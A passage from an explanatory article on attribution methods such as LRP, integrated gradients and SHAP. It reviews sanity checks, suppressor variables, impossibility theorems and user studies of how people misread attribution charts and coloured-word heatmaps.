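- In the second, it is on half of each, so it doesn't.
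- In the third, it is absent.

Networks from the first group clearly used the watermark. Their AUROC, a measure of accuracy where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class. Yet whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained at most 3% of the variation in the relevance of the watermark's area, although one would expect networks that use the watermark to give it much more relevance than the others do. Whether a test image had a watermark explained over 45%. This was true of all five attribution methods, including the epsilon and alpha-beta versions of LRP.

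This is a problem for anyone who uses heatmaps to find out whether a network has learned a shortcut, but it doesn't clearly show that the scores are unfaithful. The networks trained without watermarks also did worse on watermarked images, with an AUROC of 0.85 instead of 0.90 when the watermark was mostly on dogs. The watermark evidently affected their outputs too, so it should get some relevance. The researchers also took absolute values before comparing the scores, which would hide a difference between networks that use the watermark as evidence for "dog" and networks whose outputs it merely disrupts.

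### Randomizing the network

Another way to test a method is to change the network and see whether the heatmap changes. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorized over 95% of the training set but did no better than chance on new images. If a method gives much the same heatmap for either kind of altered network as for the normally trained one, it can't help find errors in what a network has learned.

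The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, while guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. Sixt and colleagues later found a bug that had exaggerated the failure, but guided backpropagation still failed in their tests.

Results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on whether the heatmap showed signed scores or absolute values. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. But the signs had changed so much that the rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. People who saw only absolute values could easily have mistaken the randomized network's heatmap for the original.

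Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP separately. Their results for gradient times input are relevant to LRP-0, which gives the same scores in a ReLU network, but not to the positive-only rules that practitioners used for images.

### Why some LRP rules lose the upper layers

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt et al., 2020) tested modified backpropagation methods, which replace the gradient with their own rules. Most of them gave explanations that were practically independent of the network's later layers. The last layer determines whether the network outputs "cat" or "dog", so an explanation that doesn't depend on that layer can't show why the network chose one over the other.

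The problem is easiest to see with the rule that keeps only positive contributions (α = 1, β = 0). Suppose each layer has two neurons and divides relevance according to the same matrix:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each column shows how one upper neuron splits its relevance between the two neurons below. The table shows how relevance passes down through four such layers from two opposite starting points.

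| Layers passed | Start: all on the first neuron | Start: all on the second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |
| 4 | 0.575, 0.425 | 0.567, 0.433 |

After four layers, it hardly matters where the relevance started. Every step takes a weighted average of the two columns, so the possible results move closer together. Negative shares can prevent this. If the matrix has 1.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere, the same two starting points lead to (2.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 2.5) after two layers. Both the scores and the difference between the two results have grown, which illustrates why LRP-0 is sensitive to the class but noisy.

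Sixt and colleagues prove a general version. If the matrices are non-negative and approach a limit, and no column of the limit is zero or at right angles to another, their product approaches a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix has the form $C = c\gamma^T$, so for any relevance v from above,

$$Cv = (\gamma^T v) \, c$$

The result always lies along the fixed direction c. The relevance passed down from later layers affects only its length and possibly its sign, and software usually removes differences in length by rescaling the scores for display.

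To measure this effect in real networks, the team replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors and propagated both down. At every layer, they calculated the cosine similarity between the two results, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. They call this measure cosine similarity convergence. They used 200 images and five random vectors per image, mainly on VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

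| LRP rule | Result |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 | Does not converge |
| α = 1, β = 0 | Converges very fast, with a similarity above 0.999999 even in a six-layer network |
| α = 2, β = 1 | Converges, although it allows negative shares |
| α = 5, β = 4 | Converges less strongly on VGG-16, but considerably on ResNet-50 |
| Composite of LRP-0 near the output and alpha-beta below | Starts to converge at the convolutional layers |

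The proof covers the original deep Taylor decomposition and the alpha-beta rule with α = 1, β = 0. For other alpha-beta settings, the evidence is only experimental. Sixt and colleagues don't report results for the gamma rule, but it approaches the α = 1, β = 0 rule as γ grows, so a large γ probably also loses much of the information from the upper layers.

Apart from LRP-0, which Sixt and colleagues class as a gradient method, DeepLIFT was the only modified backpropagation method that passed. It handles positive and negative relevance separately but lets each affect the other through negative weights. When they blocked this exchange, DeepLIFT also converged, which is good evidence that the exchange prevents convergence.

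The convergence was also visible in the heatmaps. The team compared the heatmap for the correct class with one for a random class, using structural similarity, a measure that is 1 for identical images. The similarity was very close to 1 for the methods that converged and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

Composites only partly solve the problem. In VGG-16, the upper layers can still strengthen or weaken whole regions of the heatmap, but in ResNet-50 they can't do even that. Its last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 × 7 positions, so relevance from different regions soon mixes.

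Another proposed remedy subtracts a heatmap for all the other classes from the heatmap for the chosen class. This makes the differences visible but no larger. Sixt and colleagues accept that convergence may not matter for every use. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, local details may be enough, because the disease affects the whole brain and there is little conflicting evidence.

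### Objections to the randomization tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues, who include several of LRP's inventors, begin *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) with two tests that give conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly on the test that randomizes the network's weights. But when the team replaced the most relevant patches of an image with blurred ones, the same methods clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

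They blame the randomization test for two reasons. The first is that a method scores well when its heatmaps before and after randomization are dissimilar, and two heatmaps of pure noise are very dissimilar. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so they may pass the test just because they are noisy.

Second, randomizing the weights in the upper layers changes only part of what the network computes. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't make it relevant. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry information around the randomized layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the new logits were still clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap should also stay partly the same.

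Strongly active neurons also tend to remain important. Suppose two groups have the same number of neurons, and every activation in one is at least ten times as large as any in the other. If the weights are random and the stronger group's contribution is positive, the chance that the weaker group contributes more is at most about 3%.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether a heatmap depends on the weights at all, but can't rank the methods that pass. This is a good argument against ranking methods by their similarity scores. It is a weaker reply to Sixt and colleagues, whose proof doesn't depend on random weights. Their comparison of two classes doesn't either, since it uses a single trained network.

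*CLEVR-XAI* argues that similar heatmaps for different classes are not surprising, because an image classifier detects all the important features whatever the class and separates the classes only at the end. In the paper's own network, the question affects the hidden layers, and LRP found the right object. The paper suggests that convergence may matter mainly in very deep networks, since its network has only 12 layers. But depth is probably not the explanation, because Sixt and colleagues found almost complete convergence in a network with six layers.

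A more likely explanation is that the question changes the activations. The rule with α = 1, β = 0 follows active neurons, so it can highlight a different object for each question even if its scores hardly depend on the answer being explained. If so, the rule can locate the evidence a network used but is a poor choice for explaining why the network scored one class above another.

### Maps that resemble the input

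*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) argues that heatmaps from guided backpropagation, deep Taylor decomposition and LRP with α = 1, β = 0 show which input information the network used, rather than a score for each input. These methods all filter out negative terms during the backward pass.

In a layer with many random weight vectors that point evenly in all directions, a neuron is active only if its weight vector points to the same side as the input. Adding up the active vectors with positive factors therefore gives a vector that points roughly towards the input. The ordinary gradient also includes negative factors, which reverse some of the vectors and make the match worse. Zheng and colleagues prove that with enough neurons, the sum without negative factors is approximately the input. A second theorem gives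 conditions under which a good match in one layer improves the match in the layer below.

This would explain why the heatmaps look sensible and why random weights barely affect them. The match is weaker in a trained network, where background such as leaves and branches disappears because it doesn't activate neurons in the higher layers, leaving edges of the main object.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the two earlier explanations on VGG-16. To challenge Binder and colleagues' explanation, they compared heatmaps from only the strongest 10% of a layer's activations with heatmaps from only the weakest 10%. The difference disappeared in the higher layers, so large activations don't seem to be essential.

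To challenge Sixt and colleagues, they set most of the upper weights to zero instead of randomizing them, and the heatmaps lost much of their content. They conclude that the methods depend on the upper layers. But the convergence proof excludes matrices with zero columns or columns at right angles, and setting so many weights to zero is likely to produce such matrices. Both theories may therefore be right about ordinary networks.

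If a heatmap shows information rather than scores, one can feed it back into the network as an image and check whether the network makes a similar decision. Zheng and colleagues did this with a small image classifier. When the heatmap alone reproduced the decision, the original prediction was more likely to be correct. They used guided backpropagation, so it is not yet known whether LRP heatmaps work as well. The theory also doesn't apply to LRP-0, which keeps negative terms.

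### Changing the explanation but not the prediction

Even a method that passes these tests can be easy to manipulate. Dombrowski and colleagues showed in 2019 that tiny changes to an image can give it a completely different heatmap while the image looks the same and the network's output hardly changes. This worked for several methods, including LRP.

The loan network shows how it is possible. Take an applicant with one year of employment, a debt of 1 and an income close to 2, where the second hidden neuron switches on or off:

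| Income | Loan score | LRP-0: income | LRP-0: years | LRP-0: debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.01 | 8.04 | 8.04 | 2 | −2 |
| 1.99 | 7.95 | 9.95 | 1 | −3 |

The loan score changes by about 1%, but the relevance of debt grows by half and that of years employed falls by half. A deep network has a huge number of such switching points, so an attacker has many ways to change the relevance scores without changing the output much.

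Dombrowski and colleagues proposed replacing the sharp corner of the ReLU with a smooth curve when computing the explanation. The relevance of debt would then be about −2.5 on both sides of the switching point. Averaging the scores over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, has a similar effect. Both methods make the scores more stable, but the scores then describe a smoothed version of the network rather than the one that made the prediction.

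Smoothing doesn't help if the person who built the model wants to mislead. Sixt and colleagues mention Viering and colleagues, who could alter Grad-CAM heatmaps arbitrarily by slightly changing the network's architecture, and Slack and colleagues, who built a biased classifier that hid its bias from LIME and SHAP. A dishonest developer can make a model behave differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP use. An auditor who suspects this should also compare the model's outputs on pairs of realistic cases that differ only in the sensitive input.

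## What can be inferred from a high score?

A long bar next to an input can lead people to believe four different things:

- The model used the input for this prediction.
- Changing the input would change the prediction.
- The input carries information about the outcome, for instance whether a patient has a disease.
- The input causes the outcome.

A faithful score is direct evidence only that the model used the input. It also predicts how changing the input would affect the model's output if the model is close to linear over the range of that change. The score alone isn't evidence that the input is informative about the actual outcome or causes it, because LRP and most related methods use only the model and its inputs, not actual outcomes.

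Under some LRP rules, a high score doesn't guarantee that the model used the input. Sarpong and Commey point out that these rules can assign relevance to an input that has no effect on the output. One such rule spreads the bias equally over the inputs. If the horsepower formula had a fourth input for the car's colour, with a weight of zero, this rule would give the colour a quarter of the bias of −206.9, or −51.7 horsepower. Scores without this kind of error are also easy to overinterpret.

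### An input that only removes noise

Suppose a blood test measures a marker of a disease, but each reading also includes a background level that varies between people and is unrelated to the disease. A second test measures only the background. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first, so $f = x_1 - x_2$. The table shows three patients with the same disease signal. The background is measured relative to the average person.

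| Signal | Background | Input 1 | Input 2 | Prediction | Score of input 1 | Score of input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | −2 | 3 | 1 | +2 |

The scores are the usual linear contributions, so LRP-0, integrated gradients, Shapley values and leave-one-out all give the same scores if the baseline is zero. On its own, the second test can't predict the disease any better than chance, yet it has the longer bar for the third patient and so appears to be the main evidence for the disease.

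Statisticians call an input a suppressor variable if it has no statistical relation to the outcome but improves predictions by removing noise from another input. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the background level of a marker differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model uses the patient's sex to correct the reading. A clinician who sees a long bar for sex could easily mistake sex for a risk factor.

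Haufe and colleagues described this problem for linear models in 2014. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* extends the analysis to many attribution methods, using two inputs with correlated noise and the best possible classifier. If the noise has a correlation of c and standard deviations of $s_1$ and $s_2$, the ratio of the classifier's weights is

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c \, \frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

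The suppressor gets a weight of zero only if the noise is uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.8 and three times as much noise in input 1, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times that of the informative input. The ratio depends partly on units, as does the large weight for length in the horsepower formula. In this setup, the suppressor's contributions are typically smaller than those of the informative input, though not for every patient.

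The plain gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and both versions of SHAP all give the suppressor a nonzero score. Deletion tests don't reveal the problem. Setting the first patient's second reading to zero raises the prediction from 3 to 5 and makes it less accurate, so methods that give this input a high score do better on a deletion test.

Wilming and colleagues also studied the problem using linear classifiers and artificial images with known suppressor pixels. They tested methods that included LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, SHAP and LIME, and found that most couldn't distinguish the suppressors from the informative pixels.

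The methods that do give suppressors a score of zero use statistics from the data. One replaces each weight with the covariance between the input and the model's output. Another is the version of deep Taylor decomposition that uses the noise as its root point. For the first patient, the root point is someone with the same background level but no disease signal, so both readings are 2 and the prediction is 0. The patient's input 1 is 3 higher than that person's and input 2 is the same, so the scores are 3 and 0.

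### A correct score for a different question

One could reply that −2 is the correct score, because the model did subtract 2. If the laboratory lost the second reading and entered a zero, the prediction would be wrong by 2. Someone who maintains the system needs to know this, and a score of zero would hide it.

Wilming and colleagues make the same distinction. In their terms, both inputs influence the model's decision, but only the first has a statistical relation to the outcome. They argue that a method should mark an input as important only if it has such a relation, because people tend to assume one when they see a high score.

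That criterion prevents one misreading but is too strict in general. Suppose a model predicts whether two coins match. Neither coin alone is related to the outcome, so both would count as unimportant under the criterion, although together they determine the outcome. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* leaves such interactions to future work.

The reply is therefore a good defence of LRP as a description of the model, but it doesn't help someone who uses the heatmap to learn about the disease, or an engineer deciding whether to remove the input. *Feature salience*, the 2026 study of watermarked images, notes that a network might use a watermark only to subtract it from the object behind it. Preventing this could make the network's predictions worse. Similarly, a model of reoffending might use race or sex only to remove their influence on other inputs,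 which could make the model fairer.

### From information to causes

An input that is informative may still not be a cause. The table adapts examples from *Feature salience*.

| Input | Informative on its own | Causes the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation that raises the risk of a disease | Yes | Yes |
| Change in an organ that results from the disease | Yes | No |
| Watermark of a photographer who mostly photographs dogs | Yes | No |
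| Background level of a marker | No | No |

A model can use any of these inputs, and the scores don't show which kind a given input is. The watermark is an example of confounding, where the input and the outcome share a cause, here the photographer. Using a confounded input isn't always a flaw. If a gene causes both a disease and a harmless change visible on a scan, the scan may be a reliable and cheap way to detect the disease.

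Confusing prediction with causation matters most when people act on an explanation. Suppose the model diagnoses the disease when its output is above zero. For the first patient, the smallest change that brings the output to zero lowers input 1 from 5 to 3.5 and raises input 2 from 2 to 3.5. This changes the diagnosis but doesn't cure the patient, because the disease causes the marker and the background is unrelated to the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) similarly notes that treating a symptom can change a model's output without affecting the underlying condition.

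Even when someone only wants to change the model's output, changing one input may also change others. In the loan network, doubling the applicant's income alone raises the output from 4 to 9, which matches income's LRP-0 score of 5. But if the applicant doubles their income by changing jobs, and the years employed drop to zero, the output rises only to 6. The attribution is correct for the network but doesn't include the link between a new job and years employed. Sarpong and Commey note that most attributions have a causal meaning only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state.

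### Bright pixels and informative pixels

*Feature salience* tests whether informative inputs at least tend to get higher scores in practice. In its main experiment, which used 9,600 photographs, the watermark was mostly on dogs, on half of each class or absent during training. The researchers trained 25 small convolutional networks for each case. They tested two versions of LRP (epsilon, and alpha-beta with α = 2, β = 1), integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and deconvolution.

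For dog photographs with a watermark, the table shows the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels divided by the average for the whole image. A value of 1 means no special emphasis on the watermark. The edge detector doesn't use a network, so its value is always the same.

| Watermark in the training images | LRP, epsilon | LRP, alpha-beta | Integrated gradients | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
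| Mostly on dogs | 1.84 | 1.94 | 1.80 | 1.58 |
| On half of each class | 1.65 | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.58 |
| Absent | 2.17 | 2.87 | 2.31 | 1.58 |

For the same photographs without a watermark, all the values were between 0.97 and 1.21. The watermark got the most relevance when it was absent from the training images, so a heatmap that highlights it doesn't show that the network has learned to associate it with dogs.

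The researchers then reversed the brightness scale, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The pictures contained the same information, and newly trained networks were about as accurate as before. But the epsilon rule and Gradient SHAP now assigned less relevance to the bright watermark than to the same area without a watermark, while the alpha-beta rule still assigned more to the watermark.

A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, stored as hue, lightness and saturation. In one training set, the researchers darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles, so a dark image was as informative as a bright one. The networks trained on this set relied on lightness, as their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when it no longer predicted the class. Yet both versions of LRP assigned the lightness values more relevance in brightened images and less in darkened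 ones, even for networks whose training images had not been altered in this way.

*Feature salience* concludes that a feature's visual prominence, especially its brightness, affects the scores more than what the network has learned does. Much of this effect probably comes from the baseline. The epsilon rule and Gradient SHAP with a zero baseline both measure from zero, so pixels close to zero get little relevance, and reversing the brightness scale changes which pixels those are. If so, the result is evidence against zero baselines as much as against attribution in general.

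To test how much of the watermark's relevance reflects a real effect on the network, one could add the watermark to a photograph and compare the change in output with the relevance. The study used only small convolutional networks and default settings, so it doesn't show how LRP composites would perform.

### Different models with the same score

Suppose an applicant's income has a score of 2, and the applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help. The table shows three models whose only input is income. In each, the applicant's income is 1 and the baseline is 0.

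| Output as income rises from 0 to 1 | Effect of slightly more income | Integrated gradients or Shapley score | LRP-0 score, bias keeps its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily to 2 | Increase | 2 | 2 |
| Rises to 3, then falls to 2 | Decrease | 2 | −2 |
| Rises to 2 halfway, then stays there | None | 2 | 0 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values give all three models the same score because they satisfy completeness. With only one input, its score must equal the difference between the output and the baseline output, 2 − 0, however the model behaves between the baseline and the input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, generalize this in a theorem about methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. The theorem requires only a weak form of linearity, which is that if a model adds up a separate function of each input, an input's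 score must depend only on its own function.

The theorem has two further assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes cases outside the range that the user asks about.
- The possible models include functions that behave in any specified way near the input and can bend elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, for any score and any local behavior, there is a model that has both. A user who knows only the score therefore can't tell whether the output would rise or fall. If they predict "rise" with probability p after seeing a score of 2, they are right with probability p about a model whose output rises and with probability 1 − p about one whose output falls. These probabilities add up to 1, the same as for someone who ignores the score and flips a coin.

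Here, "no better than random guessing" describes the worst case over all the models that the user considers possible. The scores of trained networks could still be right more than half the time, since training may rarely produce these worst cases.

Bilodeau and colleagues address this objection in two ways. They prove that for a simple family of curves with a random coefficient, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, then changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They used the scores to predict whether increasing the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data,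 but no method did well on the images.

The result of the experiment on direction depends partly on how the researchers interpreted the scores. They predicted that increasing a feature would help if its score was above some threshold. This rule fails even for a linear model when the baseline is the average case. Car A's top speed contributed −24.7 horsepower because it was below average, although raising it would increase the predicted horsepower. Integrated gradients did better with the lowest value of each feature as the baseline, which fits this explanation because no feature is then below its baseline. For images, the researchers changed single pixels, while people who look at a heatmap usually care about whole regions.

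But people do make this kind of inference. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival.

### Does the theorem apply to LRP?

Bilodeau and colleagues don't discuss LRP, and the theorem mostly doesn't apply to it. If the bias keeps its share of the relevance, LRP-0 equals gradient times input in a ReLU network. Dividing the score by the input gives the local sensitivity, so LRP-0 can distinguish the three income models. But the input scores then don't add up to the output, so LRP-0 isn't complete.

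In networks without biases, LRP-0 satisfies both completeness and linearity, but these networks aren't flexible enough for the theorem to apply. Doubling every input of such a ReLU network doubles its output, so the output can't rise and then fall as income goes from 0 to 1. Positive-only rules, and the composites that contain them, violate linearity.

LRP isn't reliable for such questions either, although the theorem doesn't cover it. Any version that passes all the relevance to the inputs must give income a score of 2 in all three models, for the same reason that integrated gradients does. LRP-0 avoids this but gives income a score of 0 in the third model, even though removing income would reduce the output from 2 to 0. A single number can't describe both the effect of changing an input slightly and the effect of removing it.

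*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) has a different impossibility result: separate scores for each feature can't represent even simple functions with just one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. This would also suit the multiplication example, where x and y only have an effect together.

### Testing the claim directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. If an applicant asks what would happen if they paid off their debt, one more run of the loan network gives the answer, which is 7 instead of 4. This avoids having to choose between LRP rules, some of which gave the debt a score of zero.

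Checking whether the model is sensitive to an input at all takes more runs, because there are many possible changes. If the output can't change faster than a known rate L, Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random trials detect an effect of at least ε within a range of δ with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\epsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, each trial has a 40% chance of detecting the effect, and five trials have a 92% chance. But the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. For ten pixels, a 90% chance takes roughly 20,000 runs. Testing a specific change, such as removing a watermark, is therefore more practical for images. Attribution scores can still help choose which changes to test first.

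Whether an input is informative depends on the data. *Feature salience* recommends combining a model that uses all the inputs with a statistical test of each input on its own. An input that the model uses but has no relation to the outcome is probably a suppressor. If an input is related to the outcome but the model doesn't use it, it may be redundant. Tests of single inputs would miss the two coins' relation to the outcome, so one should also test inputs together if an interaction is plausible.

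Finding out whether an input causes the outcome requires an experiment, or data together with defensible assumptions about what causes what. Running the model more times doesn't help, because it would give the same predictions whether a marker caused a disease or the disease caused the marker.

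## Do people read the displays correctly?

Most people can find the longest bar or the most strongly coloured word in an attribution display, but far fewer can say what the scores mean. Many draw conclusions that the display doesn't support. Researchers found this by testing readers, because people are poor judges of how well they understand a display.

### Self-reports and tests

For *EUCA* (2021), Jin, Fan and colleagues interviewed 32 people in the Vancouver area who had no technical knowledge of AI. The participants imagined using AI for tasks such as estimating their house's price or their diabetes risk, and looked at cards showing 12 kinds of explanation. The researchers reported that all the participants intuitively understood the cards with feature scores. One said a bar chart gave "really clear information that people understand instantly".

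The interviews didn't test whether people read the displays correctly, because an interviewer had already gone through each card and answered questions about it, and the scores were placeholders. Some comments suggest misreadings. One participant saw that body weight mattered more than exercise for a predicted diabetes risk, and planned to change their diet rather than go to the gym. But a longer bar for weight doesn't mean that dieting would lower the risk more than exercise would, and exercise can itself reduce weight. Another planned to focus on blood sugar because calorie intake had a shorter bar, although diet affects blood sugar.

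Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, asked people how well they understood a loan model and also tested their understanding. The correlation between people's self-ratings and their test scores was 0.33, so the ratings accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the scores.

The physicians who tried Jung and colleagues' ventilator display preferred the simple bar chart but were unsure what its percentages meant.

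### Size, sign and sum

Collaris and colleagues tested how well people read bar charts, waterfall plots and force plots. They recruited 546 people online for two experiments, looking for participants with at least a bachelor's degree. A model predicted house prices in 1970s Boston from 12 features, such as the crime rate and the number of rooms. Each participant saw two of the three displays, each for a different house, and answered nine questions about each one:

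- Two questions were about size, for example which feature contributed most.
- Four were about sign, for example which features raised the predicted price.
- Three were about additivity, for example the combined effect of two features.

The percentages below come from converting the coefficients of the researchers' regression model for the first experiment. They are estimates for a typical participant.

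| Questions | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Sign | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Additivity | 49% | 56% | 40% |

Participants could usually compare the sizes of the bars, but they got only about half of the additivity questions right. They did slightly better with a waterfall plot than with the bar chart, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had expected the waterfall plot to help because it shows the addition step by step.

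The low accuracy on sign is partly due to difficult questions. One asked which features would raise the price if the model ignored them, so the correct answers were the features with negative scores. Another asked what would happen to the predicted price if one feature increased. The correct answer was "You cannot tell", because a SHAP value doesn't show the effect of changing a feature. However, 91% of participants thought the price would rise or fall. Without this question, accuracy on sign would be roughly 55% for bar charts.

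One additivity question was also unusually strict. People had to give the smallest set of features that would put the price above a certain amount, and many gave a larger set. If any sufficient set had counted, 52% would have been right.

Participants did worse with the force plot mainly when they saw it first. Those who had already used another display did about as well with it, perhaps because they had learned from the easier chart. In the second experiment, Collaris and colleagues tested their redesigned waterfall and force plots with 279 of the 546 participants. The new designs didn't clearly improve accuracy. The force plot no longer seemed much worse than the others, but the statistical evidence for this change was weak.

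Kaufman and colleagues also compared the two SHAP plots, using different questions, and found that people understood both almost equally well. The evidence that waterfall and force plots are no better than bar charts is therefore stronger than the evidence that force plots are worse.

Self-rated familiarity with charts had no clear effect on how well people did. Those who said they knew more about AI did slightly worse overall, although they found the displays more informative.

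The results on size and sign should carry over to LRP, since readers compare bars the same way however the scores were calculated. Additivity is more complicated, because LRP scores can add up to less than the model's output. When they do, someone who adds up the bars correctly will get the wrong total unless the chart has a separate bar for the missing part.

### Coloured words

With coloured text, even the size of a score is hard to read. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 short sentences each from reviews. Each word was shaded between white and red, and the shade supposedly showed the word's importance to a model that classifies the sentiment of reviews. Participants rated the importance of one word per sentence to the model from 1 to 7, which gave 7,500 ratings.

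The scores were random and different for each participant, so a long word was no more likely to have a high score than a short one. Any general tendency to rate long words higher had to come from the readers.

The colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, so people did mostly follow the display. But several other things also affected how important a word seemed:

- **Length:** Ratings rose with the length of the word up to about eight letters, then fell. The initial rise probably occurred because a longer word has a larger coloured area.
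- **Sentiment:** Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, as if people were partly judging which words would matter to them.
- **The rest of the sentence:** The same shade got a lower rating if other words were darker or the sentence was longer.
- **Practice:** Ratings rose over the course of the 150 sentences.

Participants' comments fit these results. One gave the word "Best" a 2 because other words in the sentence were a deeper red. Another gave a red full stop only a 3 because they didn't see why it would be important.

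Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model. Word length, sentence length and practice again affected the ratings, and so did capital letters. A third experiment, with 60 people and 9,000 ratings, used real scores from integrated gradients. Word length still distorted the ratings, so the effect isn't limited to random scores.

The third experiment also compared coloured text with a bar chart that gave every word the same space for its bar, separate from the text. This removed the effect of word length. Because the bars also had a fixed top and bottom, the researchers expected people to judge each bar on its own rather than against the others, but a word's rank within the sentence still affected its rating.

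They also tried correcting the colours by lightening words that people tend to overrate and darkening words that people underrate. This removed the effect of practice, but word length now distorted the ratings in a different way.

Neighbouring words also affect how people interpret a word's score. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of task with 150 Wikipedia sentences. Sixty-four people rated words with random scores and 36 rated words with SHAP scores.

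With random scores, a dark word could make the next word seem more important if the two formed a phrase, as when a dark "New" came before a moderately coloured "York". If the words didn't belong together, a dark neighbour made the rated word seem less important. The pattern was different with SHAP scores. Within a phrase, the word to the right now affected the rating, and could raise or lower it depending on how strongly the rated word was coloured.

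The neighbour effects are therefore less certain than the word-length effect, which Jacovi and colleagues replicated in both groups. Colour explained far more of the variation in the ratings than neighbours did, and two of the three neighbour effects with random scores were barely statistically significant.

Both studies are relevant to LRP because people who misread random colours will probably misread LRP's colours in the same way. Jacovi and colleagues question whether displays should score single words. An LRP display could add the relevances of "New" and "York" and give the phrase one colour, though scores with opposite signs would partly cancel.

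The results are less informative about signed heatmaps, because Schuff and colleagues used only shades from white to red, whereas LRP displays usually also use blue for negative relevance. Their participants treated very light shades as different in kind from white, which suggests that people could also misread scores near zero on a two-sided scale.

### Reading more into a chart than it shows

The 91% of participants who thought they could predict the effect of changing a feature had inferred more than the chart showed. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tested for this kind of mistake with 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning.

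Participants saw four kinds of explanation for models that predict the risk of a disease. One was a bar chart of each feature's overall importance to the model. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The first statement was about something the explanation showed, for example that glucose was the most important feature. For the bar chart, 68% judged this first statement correctly.

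The second statement was about something the explanation didn't show. For the bar chart, the statement was that a higher body mass index and insulin level would increase the predicted risk. The chart didn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the risk, so the correct answer was that one couldn't infer this. Only about 20% of participants gave that answer, judging by the coefficients of the study's regression model. Those who got it wrong were more confident than those who got it right.

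People did better on this kind of question (39%) with a text listing the changes to a person's values that would reverse the prediction. But only 53% understood the information the text did contain. Xuan and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to overinterpret the explanations they find easier. This pattern is plausible but not established, because they tested only four kinds of explanation and used a different pair of statements for each.

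Their bar charts had no signs and described the whole model, while an LRP chart has signs and describes one prediction. Adding signs may not solve the problem, since the house-price charts had them and almost everyone still drew an unsupported conclusion. A sign may even encourage the mistake, because "this feature lowered the price" sounds much like "more of this feature would lower the price".

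That inference would be right for some LRP-0 scores if the increase is slight, because those scores reflect the output's sensitivity to the input, but it doesn't hold for LRP rules in general. The bars look the same either way, so the display needs a note on whether readers can make the inference.

### Charts, text and percentages

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tested whether text is clearer than a chart. They applied QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer, to fictional patients with symptoms such as indigestion. The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students.

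All participants saw SHAP scores as a bar chart. For comparison, half also saw leave-one-out scores as a bar chart, and the other half saw those scores as a list of sentences such as "difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793%". Participants rated how well they understood each explanation on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Participants | SHAP chart | Leave-one-out chart | Leave-one-out text |
|---|---|---|---|
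| Public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Medical students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |

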